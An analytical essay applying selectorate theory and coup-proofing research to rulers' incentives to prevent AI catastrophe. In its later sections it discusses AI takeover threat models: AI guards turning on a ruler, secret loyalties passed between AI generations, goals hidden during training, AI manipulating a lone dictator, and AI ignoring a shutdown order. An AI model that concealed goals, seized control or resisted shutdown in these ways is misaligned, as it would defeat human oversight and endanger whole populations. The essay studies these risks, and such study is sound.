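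A place in a shelter is a private good, so the cost of sheltering a ruler's supporters as well grows with the size of his coalition. At $10 million a place, a dictator can shelter 100 supporters for $1 billion. An elected leader with 10 million supporters would need $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. He could still save himself, but the only affordable way to protect the people who keep him in office is to lower the risk for the whole country.

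### What disaster deaths do to a leader's career

Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) argue in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* that floods show the same difference between small and large coalitions. A ruler with a very small coalition can let large areas flood with little harm to his cronies, and can compensate the few who lose something. As the number of his essential supporters grows, he can protect them only with defences that also protect many other people.

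Quiroz Flores and Smith used selectorate theory to predict how disasters affect leaders' careers and tested the predictions on 1,111 leaders who held office between 1961 and 2004. Their disaster figures come from EM-DAT, an international database that includes any event that kills at least ten people or affects at least 100.

For a leader with the smallest kind of coalition, a year with five disasters raises the risk of losing office by about 20 percent compared with a year without any. The number of deaths hardly changes that risk. A leader with the largest kind of coalition is slightly safer after five disasters that kill nobody, perhaps because he can hand out aid and look competent. If those disasters kill 10,000 people, his risk of losing office nearly doubles.

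That last figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve that Quiroz Flores and Smith fitted. Democracies lose 10,000 people to disasters in only about one year in 500, so most of the evidence comes from much smaller events. Because the model uses the logarithm of deaths, the first 100 deaths already raise a democratic leader's risk by about 40 percent. The finding that voters punish leaders for disaster deaths is therefore better supported than any estimate for a very large disaster.

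Quiroz Flores and Smith found a similar pattern in protests. In the most autocratic countries, protests increase by about 2 percent with each additional disaster but do not vary with the number of deaths. In democracies, people protest more when more people die, although this effect disappears in the models that count individual protests. They suggest that disasters lead to protests by crowding unhappy people into camps, where they can organise, and perhaps by weakening the police. The location of the disaster also matters. They contrast China's large relief effort after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, an important province, with its half-hearted response to a 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai.

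Quiroz Flores and Smith also find that more people die in disasters in countries with small coalitions, and that extra national wealth reduces deaths only where coalitions are large. These results come from comparing countries in the same region and year. The results mostly disappear when each country is compared with itself over time, which they attribute to political institutions rarely changing. Some other lasting difference between the countries could therefore explain part of the gap in deaths.

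Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues, in *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, used rainfall records instead of disaster reports because governments differ in how well they report deaths. They studied 1,495 leaders between 1950 and 2010. Very heavy rain raised the chance that a fully authoritarian leader would lose office by regular means within four years from 9.6 to 20.4 percent. For a fully democratic leader, the chance barely changed, from 62.4 to 60.6 percent. Floods had no significant effect on coups and revolutions, and droughts had no significant effect on either kind of removal. One possible reading is that a ruling group sometimes replaces its figurehead after a flood to calm the public and keep power.

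A disaster can thus endanger a dictator's job even if the deaths do not. That risk gives him little reason to protect people from a storm, because he can't stop it and gains almost nothing by limiting the deaths. But he may be able to prevent an AI disaster, so fear for his job would give him some reason to act even if he expected to survive. The effect is modest, because a dictator whose yearly risk of losing office rises from 5 percent to 6 percent has much less to fear than one who expects to die.

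### Sea-level stations and coastal capitals

If separability matters, dictators should protect the public better when they and their supporters live in the path of the danger. In *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores (2015) tested this by counting countries' sea-level stations, which measure the height of the sea and can help warn people about a tsunami or storm surge. He treated the number of stations as a lower bound on a country's protection against ocean dangers, and looked at whether countries have more stations when their leaders depend on large coalitions and when their capitals are close to the coast.

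Both are associated with more stations. Quiroz Flores argues that even an autocrat will pay for large-scale protection if the members of his coalition are themselves in danger, as they are when the capital is near the coast.

However, leaders in all political systems install more stations when the capital is near the coast, so an exposed dictator may still install far fewer than an exposed democratic leader.

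The pattern may have other causes. A country whose capital is a port may want to measure the sea for its shipping, whoever governs it. Stations are also cheap compared with sea walls or evacuation plans, so a dictator willing to buy one might still refuse to give up a profitable technology.

### Burma's inland capital

A ruler can also move the capital. In November 2005 the generals who ruled Burma (Myanmar) ordered government departments to leave Yangon, near the coast, for a site about 240 miles to the north. They named the new capital Naypyidaw, which means "Abode of Kings".

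On May 2, 2008, Cyclone Nargis hit Burma's coast, killing about 138,000 people and badly damaging Yangon. Beech (2008), in *Postcard*, described the capital, Naypyidaw, as spotless, nearly empty and untouched by the storm, and The New York Sun's *Burma Capital Flourishes as Millions Suffer* reported that construction there continued. According to Quiroz Flores and Smith, the government made no effort to evacuate people before the storm and afterwards prevented survivors from seeking help in larger towns. Within a week soldiers were driving them out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. Quiroz Flores and Smith comment that "Dead people cannot revolt" and see the government's treatment of survivors as a way of preventing protest.

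Protection from storms does not seem to have been the reason for the move. Maung Aung Myoe (2006), in *The Road to Naypyitaw*, offers six possible explanations:

- The army wanted to stop leaks of secret information.
- Yangon was vulnerable to an invasion from the sea.
- The new site controlled the main roads between the north and south of the country.
- The British had made Yangon the capital, so leaving it was a break with colonial rule.
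- Civil servants who lived among the public had joined the 1988 uprising, and in a separate city they would be less likely to do so again.
- Astrologers may have recommended the move.

Eyewitnesses told Inter Press Service that workers were also building bunkers and tunnels at the site. The generals spent money to protect themselves from spies, invaders and their own people, and this also protected them from the cyclone. A ruler may thus escape a disaster because of precautions he took against something else.

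Moving the capital inland did not protect it from earthquakes. In March 2025 a 7.7-magnitude quake destroyed at least 20 buildings in Naypyidaw, according to Myanmar Now's *Civil servants left homeless as Myanmar's capital reels*. Many of the victims were family members of government employees, and little was known about damage to the generals' own mansions.

This time the government quickly appealed for international aid. In Reuters' *In Myanmar's 'Abode of Kings', earthquake hits home of military power* (2025), an analyst said the damage to the capital was probably part of the reason. The quake had harmed the military elite and the patronage networks of the country's ruler, Min Aung Hlaing, and the analyst thought it put his regime at considerable risk. Some commentators said Naypyidaw seemed to be getting more help than Mandalay and Sagaing, where the quake had flattened whole neighbourhoods.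 But ordinary residents of the capital did not feel well looked after. One said nobody came for people trapped in the rubble until the following evening.

The difference between 2008 and 2025 is what we would expect from separability, but two disasters are a weak test. By 2025 Burma had a different ruler, who was fighting a civil war and may have had other reasons to want foreign help.

### Putin's quarantine

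A ruler cannot avoid an epidemic just by moving inland, because the people he meets can bring it to him. Vladimir Putin dealt with this in 2020 by controlling whom he met. The Irish Times' *Return to normal life, Russians were told* reports that Russia's Federal Protective Service ordered tunnels that sprayed visitors with disinfectant. Putin held most of his meetings by video, and people who wanted to see him in person generally had to quarantine for up to two weeks first. Elderly veterans had to spend two weeks at an isolated health resort before they could sit near him at a parade in June.

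Life outside went back to normal much sooner. Moscow's mayor announced the end of the city's lockdown in June, and people could eat inside restaurants two weeks later. Critics said the government had hurried the reopening to improve the public's mood before a July 1 vote that would allow Putin to remain president until 2036.

Russia spent heavily to protect Putin from COVID-19, but the cost was small for a country. Meduza's *Self-isolating for Putin* (2021) reports a BBC investigation's finding that the department that manages the president's property received more than 6.4 billion rubles, or nearly $85 million, for measures against the virus. It spent a significant part of this on quarantine for people due to be near Putin, including pilots, photographers and medical staff. Even the full $85 million comes to about 58 cents for each of Russia's roughly 146 million people.

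Russia had almost one million more deaths than expected between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2022). The state statistics agency attributed about 662,000 deaths to the virus, more than twice as many as the government's task force had reported. Researchers at IIASA, an institute in Austria, and a separate study described in the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Beyond COVID-19 deaths* both estimated over one million excess deaths.

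None of this proves that more people died because Putin was safe. His government imposed a lockdown in the spring of 2020, and Russian scientists developed a vaccine. The Irish Times also compares him with Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro, then the elected presidents of the United States and Brazil, who played down the virus and disliked limits on their own movements. They shared more of the public's danger than Putin did and still failed to control the epidemic. Exposure does not make a leader careful if he thinks the danger is small. Putin took the danger to himself seriously but still let ordinary life resume.

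His bubble was imperfect. In September 2021 he went into isolation after people around him caught the virus (The Moscow Times, 2021). This risk might give a ruler some interest in public health, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 50 new people enter his bubble every two weeks, and that one in 1,000 of them is still infectious after quarantine. Over a year 1,300 people enter, and the chance that at least one brings in the virus is 73 percent. If public measures cut infections in the country to a tenth, that chance would fall to 12 percent.

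Instead, he can keep the same 50 people inside for the whole year, which lowers the chance to about 5 percent without closing any restaurants.

### Which AI catastrophes would reach the ruler

AI could cause some disasters that a ruler could escape as easily as Nargis, and others that he could not escape at all. The table sorts five kinds by what might protect him, assuming that he governs one of the affected countries.

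| Kind of catastrophe | What might spare the ruler | What he would probably lose anyway | How far fear for himself is a reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing for long | Everything | Fully |
| Sudden takeover by AI | Very little | Office, and perhaps life | Fully, or nearly so |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolation, private doctors, early vaccines | Little, unless the state breaks down | Partly |
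| Attack on infrastructure | Generators, stored supplies, distance | Revenue and some control | Mainly through his office |
| Slow loss of human influence | Wealth and rank, perhaps for decades | Real power, at a late stage | Weakly |

The argument from the ruler's own survival is strongest for human extinction. A bunker might keep a ruler alive for months or years after everyone else died, but supplies run out and machines break. Unlike a storm, an AI system that treated people as a threat could also search for survivors.

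The ruler's belief in his bunker matters as much as how well it works. A ruler who wrongly thought his bunker would save 90 percent of his stake would spend nothing on prevention, just as he would if he were right. The risk of extinction therefore makes him careful only if he accepts that he has nowhere to hide. People who want to persuade him to guard against an AI catastrophe may need to talk about bunkers as well as AI.

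In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control before people can respond. The ruler might be in more danger than an ordinary farmer, because he commands the army and could order a shutdown. The AI systems would therefore have to deal with him early, and they might do so through machines he had bought to protect himself. Exile has saved many deposed dictators, but it would be useless if AI controlled every country. Even if everyone survived, he would still lose his office. That gives him the same reason to make an extra effort to prevent a takeover as an autocrat has to win a war when he realises that defeat would remove him from power.

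A ruler would have a much better chance of saving himself alone from an engineered pandemic. He could repeat Putin's precautions, and if his scientists developed a vaccine he could have the first doses. A hundred doses for his coalition are a cheap private good, whereas a vaccine for a whole population requires factories and months of work. These measures would help him less against a worse disease. A virus that spread for weeks without symptoms could get through a short quarantine, and one that killed half the population would take many of the soldiers, engineers and taxpayers he depends on. He therefore has a strong selfish reason to prevent an epidemic that would destroy his state, but a weak one to prevent an epidemic that would kill 1 percent of his people.

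AI could also help someone shut down a country's electricity, water or banks. A ruler can survive such an attack on generators and stored food, though he may struggle to govern. Naypyidaw after the 2025 earthquake gives some idea of the conditions. Reuters found officials working without power, water or internet on the lawn beside the ruined foreign ministry. Yet early reports suggested that Myanmar's army had lost little equipment, and an opposition group said the army was still bombing towns. A ruler may feel fairly safe if his armed forces can still fight, but he has more reason to worry if the attack stops him from paying his soldiers.

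### A slow loss of power that leaves the ruler comfortable

Some AI catastrophes might happen gradually, without an attack or a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do more of the work.

The argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can cause trouble if the government treats them badly enough. If AI becomes better and cheaper at these jobs, a company or country that keeps relying on humans will fall behind its competitors. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but together they remove these reasons for companies and governments to serve people.

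Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer be sure of basic necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. At worst, humans could go extinct.

A dictator would probably enjoy the early stages. He could tax AI profits instead of his people's earnings. If machines did much of the work of his police and officials, he would need a smaller winning coalition (W) and could keep more money for himself. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest.

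Later he could lose power too. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues think that politicians as well as citizens could lose control of real decisions. Selectorate theory assumes that a leader wants office and money. He could keep both long after his decisions had stopped mattering, so the theory doesn't predict that he would object.

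He might object for other reasons, since many rulers seem to like giving orders that have some effect. But he would have to notice the change while he could still reverse it, and he would face no threat to his life on any single day. A ruler who would refuse a 5 percent risk of sudden death could accept a hundred small steps towards the same end, each making his job easier that year.

The first half of this account has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to listen less to their citizens. The second half has no such precedent, because oil money made those rulers more secure, and oil can't draft laws or command police, as AI might. Whether AI would leave a dictator more powerful or make him irrelevant depends on how well he can control the systems that work for him.

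### When the ruler can escape some of the danger

A real ruler would face several of these dangers at once. Suppose the 10 percent risk in the earlier example consists of a 2 percent risk of extinction or takeover and an 8 percent risk of disasters he expects to escape. He still has $100 billion at stake, but only the 2 percent risk threatens it. How much the public gains from his fear then depends on what kind of safety he can buy.

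If every safety measure reduced all the risks in the same proportion, the ruler would spend about $700 million and cut the total risk from 10 percent to 5 percent. If he could buy protection against extinction and takeover separately, at the same price, he would spend the same amount but halve only the 2 percent risk of those two disasters. The other 8 percent would remain, so the total would be 9 percent. A ruler who could not escape any of these disasters would cut the total to 1 percent.

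It would be hard for a ruler to keep the benefits of a limit on building the most capable AI systems to himself, because the limit could make takeovers, engineered viruses and cyberattacks less likely for everyone. Checks on who can order synthetic DNA mainly reduce the risk of a pandemic, and a ruler with a good quarantine and the first doses of a vaccine could decide to do without those checks.

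## AI as a guard that could overthrow its master

A quarantine would not protect a ruler from the machines that guarded him. For a dictator, losing control of AI would be much like a coup, in which people he has armed and promoted stop obeying him. Dictators watch for coups more closely than for floods or epidemics, with good reason. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures in *The Guardianship Dilemma* by McMahon and Slantchev (2015). A ruler who thought of AI as another general might therefore be very careful with it, even if he cared nothing for the public.

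### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army to protect him from foreign enemies and rebels, but an army strong enough to do that is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Five centuries ago, Machiavelli warned princes that they could not trust a skilled mercenary captain and that an unskilled one would ruin them anyway.

McMahon and Slantchev model the dilemma as a simple game. The ruler chooses a general and gives him troops and weapons. The strength of the general's army, x, is his skill multiplied by these resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. The ruler's bodyguard has a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1). Afterwards an outside threat of size T arrives, and the general, if he is still in command, defeats it with probability x/(x + T).

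Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

b·x/(x + T) ≥ [x/(x + 1)]·[x/(x + T)] − c

A bigger outside threat makes both the general's post and a successful coup worth less to him, since he may not live to enjoy either, but the losses from staging a coup stay the same. A general who faces a very strong enemy therefore has little to gain from rebelling, and the ruler can safely give him a large army. A weaker enemy is a harder problem for the ruler, as the table shows. The table uses the paper's example, in which b is 0.25, c is 0.3 and the general is 16 times as skilled as the ruler.

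| | Small threat (T = 1) | Large threat (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Army the ruler would choose if he could trust the general | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Largest army with which the general stays loyal | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Army the ruler actually provides | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Ruler's chance of survival | 69% | 50% |

An army of 3.0 would defeat the small threat 75 percent of the time, but its general would rebel, so the ruler settles for a weaker army that would win 69 percent of the time. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat always puts safety from his general ahead of safety from his enemies, and no coup takes place.

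They explain real coups by the fact that generals often know more about the enemy than rulers do. Suppose the ruler is certain the threat is large and provides an army of 4.0, but the general knows the threat is small. The general rebels, with an 80 percent chance of success, and the ruler has only a 4 percent chance of surviving both the coup and the enemy. If the ruler instead believes a large threat is small, his army stays loyal, but his chance of surviving the threat drops from 50 to 35 percent.

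An AI guard would be harder to keep loyal. A general could lose his salary and privileges, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI. He also fears prison or execution, whereas "You can't send an AI to the gulag", as Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it. If b were zero and c only 0.05, the strongest guard the ruler could trust would have a strength of about 0.3 and would defeat even the small threat less than a quarter of the time.

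Rulers have other ways to reassure human commanders. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by rebels last so long because the leader shares power with commanders who fought beside him, and their history together makes his promises believable. A ruler has no such history with an AI. He might also depend on the AI for intelligence reports, in which case it would have far more information than he did about the threats he faced. The game also assumes that he knows how much the guard gains from loyalty, but nobody can yet determine an AI's goals with confidence.

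McMahon and Slantchev reject the common idea that dictators should pick incompetent generals. A general's ability to stage a coup depends only on his skill multiplied by his resources, and resources cost money, so the ruler does better with a brilliant general and a smaller army. For AI, the equivalent would be using the most capable system available and strictly limiting what it can reach. With the small threat, a system 1,000 times as skilled as the ruler could be given only about 1/450 of his bodyguard's resources. This would require that the ruler know how capable the system was and that the system be unable to get more resources for itself.

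### What rulers give up to be safe from their armies

Many rulers have accepted weaker armies in return for personal safety. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. There were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. The three governments gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies to watch the officers and each other. They also trained their regular officers well, which made them more aware of how many units a coup would need and how easily it could go wrong.

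In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the ruling party's security chief, nearly overthrew Iraq's rulers. His plan was poor and he had little political support, but he was the regime's only security chief. The rulers learned the value of rival agencies and set up more of them.

In Syria, the second army itself became a danger. In 1984 Rifaat al-Asad, who commanded a force called the Defense Companies, challenged his brother, President Hafez al-Asad, in a long stand-off around Damascus. Other special units helped the president through the crisis, and Rifaat backed down after a face-to-face meeting. Hafez sent him to Moscow with a planeload of senior officers, and Rifaat ended up in comfortable exile in Geneva. The president then reduced the core of the Defense Companies to a regular army division.

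These precautions made the three countries weaker in war. The second army got the best weapons and much of the reserve, but the ruler might not release it when the front needed help, and ordinary front-line units waited longer for new equipment. *The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) argues that governments afraid of coups waste military power in how they promote and train officers, organise command and handle information. Muammar Qaddafi, who took power in a coup, deliberately kept Libya's army weak. Powell (2017) argues that coup-proofing can also make civil war more likely, because a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send his best units away from the capital.

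Limits on AI would involve a similar sacrifice. A ruler who kept AI out of his weapons, or required people to approve its decisions, would have a slower and weaker army. The history of coup-proofing suggests that some rulers would accept this. It is better evidence than their response to storms, because coups threatened rulers themselves, and they gave up something they valued to prevent them.

But rulers knew about the danger of coups from experience. Syria had three successful ones in 1949 alone, whereas no ruler has yet lost office to an AI. Precautions against coups also worked less well than rulers' sacrifices for them might suggest. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that the risk of one remained high even for rulers who had been in office a long time. A ruler who only delayed an AI takeover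 would still eventually lose everything.

### Harari's argument about winning one ruler's trust

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are probably the weakest point in humanity's defences against AI. He thinks the easiest way for an AI to take power would be to win the trust of a paranoid ruler. He compares such a ruler to Tiberius, the Roman emperor who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of the news that reached him.

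In a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one man. Harari has also said that the only thing missing is for those at the top "to develop enough trust in the algorithm".

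These extra centres of power could make a takeover much less likely. Counting the president, there are seven. Suppose an AI has a one in five chance of winning over each, and needs at least four to take control. If the seven fail independently, its chance of success is about 3 percent, compared with 20 percent against a single ruler. But if they all relied on the same AI system for advice, a trick that worked on one might work on all of them, and the chance could again be close to 20 percent. Winning over the president alone might also be enough if AI ran the army and obeyed only him.

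The legal scholar Veitch (2025) doubts that democracies have much of an advantage. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that both kinds of government are building AI into their basic functions and that neither will be able to hold it to account. An autonomous AI is not a legal person, so courts cannot punish it, and threats of punishment do not deter it. Harari's contrast therefore applies best to an attempt to capture the people at the top, and less well if both kinds of government gradually come to depend on systems they cannot replace.

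A dictator's greater vulnerability to AI might make him more careful. In the earlier model of safety spending, a higher starting risk makes a ruler spend more without changing the risk he ends up accepting, so the dictator's extra caution would cancel out his extra vulnerability.

But one-man rule may also make safety more expensive, because the ruler has fewer independent people to check the AI. If every reduction in risk cost twice as much, a ruler who would have reduced the risk to 1 percent would stop at 2 percent. The problem is even worse in Harari's story, where the ruler trusts his AI and so sees no reason to spend anything on safety.

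Dictators may trust an AI guard even though they are suspicious people. A ruler who suspects all his generals may be especially glad of a guard that has no ambitions he can see.

### AI in place of soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why such a guard would appeal to a ruler. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out his policies. These people can refuse, and soldiers often do when ordered to support a coup. AI good enough to do their jobs could be built to obey one person. It would not need pay or promotion, and the ruler could later use it to replace even the allies who helped him take power.

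Their example shows how this might begin without anyone plotting it. A country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The hurried developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without deciding which comes first. The robots would then carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. This could happen in a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

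By Quinlivan's figures, a ruler today can need 20 members of the security forces for every 1,000 inhabitants to keep order during a serious internal conflict. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belonged, made up 12 percent of the population and could supply fewer than 14 per 1,000 even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined. If machines did nine tenths of the work, a ruler would need only 2 per 1,000, and a group making up less than 2 percent of the population could supply them. Most members of the security forces would not be in his winning coalition, but he has to keep their commanders content.

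AI can already do some of this work. Feldstein argues that it helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents and costs much less than older methods of surveillance. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee has said that its software searches terabytes of video and identifies hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. But AI still makes mistakes that matter politically. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that the police must decide how suspicious someone has to look before the software raises an alert. They harass and anger harmless people if they set the level low, and miss real opponents if they set it high.

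Before AI lets a ruler govern without supporters, it may also give him new ones. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) uses the example of China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission in charge of science and technology. The state promotes AI companies that fit Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that people who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, though he thinks nobody yet knows how far this will go. In selectorate theory, a larger supply of possible supporters makes each existing one easier to replace. Xi could then give his old supporters less, even if he still needed as many supporters as before.

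Those old supporters might resist. Kaire's research on economic reform found that dictators who opened their economies risked a coup by insiders afraid of losing influence, and often repressed the opposition to reassure those insiders. Generals would have more to fear from robots that could replace their whole army than those insiders did from reform. They would also have to act before the robots arrived in large numbers, so a ruler might be in most danger during the changeover.

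If he expects to get through that period, the exchange can look very good to him. If his generals have a 5 percent chance of deposing him each year and an AI guard would have a 1 percent chance, switching reduces his risk of losing office over ten years from 40 percent to about 10 percent. His subjects' risk of an AI takeover rises from nothing to the same 10 percent. A military coup would have given them a different dictator, whom someone might later remove, but they might never recover from an AI takeover. Selectorate theory treats both events as the loss of his office, so a ruler who thinks as the theory assumes would put AI in charge of the army because he fears coups, even though that fear was supposed to make him careful with AI.

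The ruler might also be wrong about whom the machines would obey. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear a competent army mainly because it can often survive a change of regime, and so has little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. AI guards might have even less reason to save him. If they obeyed whoever held the codes, someone who stole the codes could take over the whole army at once.

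### What happens to public spending

Ordinary people gained some of their political power because rulers needed them. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the origins of modern democracies and finds that leaders extended the vote partly to raise large armies. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Public schooling also appealed to leaders because industry needed educated workers. Von Knebel expects automation to weaken both motives, and thinks a military advantage from AI could also make autocrats harder to overthrow.

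The worked example from selectorate theory shows what might happen if the dictator with a $1 billion budget needed fewer supporters and the other numbers stayed the same.

| Human supporters he needs | Spending on public goods | Total paid to supporters | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.5 million | $250 million | $747 million |
| 10 | $250,000 | $250 million | $750 million |
| None | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion, minus the cost of the AI |

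A ruler who replaces 90 of his 100 supporters cuts public spending by nine tenths but keeps only about $2 million more for himself. The ten who remain each receive ten times as much, because a challenger could offer them more too. He gains far more by replacing the last ten, because he keeps the $250 million he was paying them and nobody is left who can desert him.

AI might also make public goods cheaper, for example by doing much of a doctor's work. If the relative price of public goods fell to a tenth of what it was, a ruler with ten supporters would again devote about 1 percent of his spending to them, but the lower price would make no difference to a ruler with no supporters to please.

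The ruler's other reason to provide schools and clinics is that they raise tax revenue. That reason would weaken if machines produced most of what he taxed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that elites who no longer depended on human workers would have an incentive to undo public education and no incentive to pay a basic income to people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast.

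Spending on protection from AI would follow a different pattern, because the ruler's own life is at stake. In the earlier comparison, a dictator with 100 supporters accepted a risk of 0.9 percent. With ten supporters, he would accept only slightly more, 1 percent, since most of his caution was already for himself. An elected leader with 10 million supporters accepted a risk of 0.01 percent. If he used AI to seize power and then needed only ten supporters, he too would accept 1 percent, 100 times as much as before. On these numbers, a fall in W would reduce AI safety much more in a democracy than in an existing dictatorship.

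### Obedient AI and safe AI

Alignment is AI researchers' term for making an AI pursue the goals that people intend, but it doesn't specify which people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself, and Carvalho asks "who controls those who control the AI". A ruler may want AI to be perfectly aligned, provided the goals it pursues are his.

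To get a loyal AI guard, a ruler would have to pay for some work that protects everyone. His AI might have what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve him while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built it or a foreign government. Whoever planted this loyalty might need to corrupt only one generation of AI. If that generation helped build the next, it could pass the loyalty on until the army was using an AI that had it.

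Davidson and colleagues compare this with AI that acquires a goal by accident during training and conceals it. Developers look for both problems in similar ways, by testing how the AI behaves in many situations, studying its internal workings, and examining the data and code used to train it. A dictator who ordered these checks because he feared foreign spies might therefore discover a goal that nobody had intended. Good computer security and a reliable way to switch the AI off would protect his subjects as well as him.

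He would even have reason to follow one of their recommendations against coups and buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Asad survived his brother's challenge with the help of rival units, and a ruler might hope to use one AI system against another in the same way. This would not work if the suppliers had all built their products from the same underlying model, since those products could share a hidden goal.

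When a ruler gives an illegal or dangerous order, he wants an AI that carries it out, but the public is safer with one that refuses. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that several groups have access to the most capable systems, and that no single person command enough military AI to seize power. A dictator would see each of these rules as a threat. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have good reason to support such protections before anyone knows who will benefit from a coup, but a dictator already expects to be the one giving the orders.

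The ruler's wish for obedience could also make him more likely to lose control. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone might seize power using AI that only appears loyal, then rule until the AI removes him. The officers and engineers who could have stopped him might also have been able to stop the AI. If he has replaced them all with copies of the same AI, he has no one else to send when it ignores his order to shut down.

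## Rulers for whom losing office means prison or death

A ruler is most likely to want an AI guard when he thinks his own people are about to overthrow him. How much danger he will accept to get one depends on what he expects to happen if they succeed. An elected president who loses office can retire, but a dictator may be imprisoned or executed. A ruler who expects his successors to kill him has less to lose from a catastrophe that would also kill him.

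### What happens to leaders who fall

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans report that 41 percent of non-democratic leaders who left office between 1919 and 2004 went into exile, were jailed or were killed within a year. The figure for democratic leaders was 7 percent.

The first figure covers very different fates, since exile can be comfortable. It also combines dictators who stepped down peacefully with those whom soldiers removed by force, so a dictator who fears a coup should probably expect a risk higher than 41 percent.

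Debs and Goemans find that autocrats' hold on office depends more on how a war turns out than democrats' does, and that defeat threatens autocrats more. Selectorate theory's originators argue instead that defeat removes autocrats from office less often than it removes democrats.

Both could be right if they are comparing different things. Suppose defeat raises a democratic leader's chance of losing office from 40 to 50 percent, and an autocrat's from 10 to 30 percent. The defeated autocrat is still more likely to keep his job than the defeated democrat, but defeat has raised his risk by twice as much. The added risk matters when a ruler decides whether to fight, because he would have faced the rest anyway. That added risk is also worse for him if losing office means jail.

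The disagreement matters because autocrats' wars are weak evidence about AI if the autocrats expected to survive defeat. If Debs and Goemans are right, many autocrats went to war even though they risked losing office, and perhaps their lives, if defeated. They argue that the prospect of harsh punishment makes a ruler less willing to offer the concessions that would keep the peace, which would make fear for himself part of the reason an autocrat fights.

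### How much risk he would accept

Suppose a ruler can use AI to cut his chance of being overthrown from d₀ to d₁, but doing so creates a probability q of a catastrophe that would kill him. He values staying in office at 1, death at 0 and losing office at O. A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement might put O at 0.9, while one who expects execution would put it at 0.

If he does without the AI, his prospects are worth

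(1 − d₀) + d₀O = 1 − d₀(1 − O)

If he uses it, he first has to escape the catastrophe, and then he faces the lower chance of overthrow:

(1 − q)[1 − d₁(1 − O)]

Setting the two equal gives the largest risk of catastrophe that he would accept:

q* = 1 − [1 − d₀(1 − O)]/[1 − d₁(1 − O)]

| Chance of overthrow | Execution afterwards (O = 0) | A much worse life afterwards (O = 0.5) | Comfortable retirement (O = 0.9) |
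|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 1% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Falls from 30% to 10% | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| Falls from 90% to 10% | 89% | 42% | 8% |

In the middle row, a ruler who expects execution accepts about 11 times as much risk as one who expects to retire in comfort. A 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, which is Hinton's estimate, would deter the ruler who expects to retire but not the one who expects execution. If a coup were certain to succeed and its leaders were certain to kill the ruler, he would accept any risk short of certain death.

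The figures from Debs and Goemans give a rough estimate of O for a typical leader. If a peaceful retirement is worth 0.9, and exile, jail and death are all worth nothing, O is about 0.53 for autocrats and 0.84 for democratic leaders. To cut their chance of losing office from 30 to 10 percent, the autocrat would accept up to a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills them, and the democratic leader up to 3 percent. Treating exile as no better than death exaggerates the difference between the two leaders, although a coup is probably more dangerous to an autocrat than the average departure from office.

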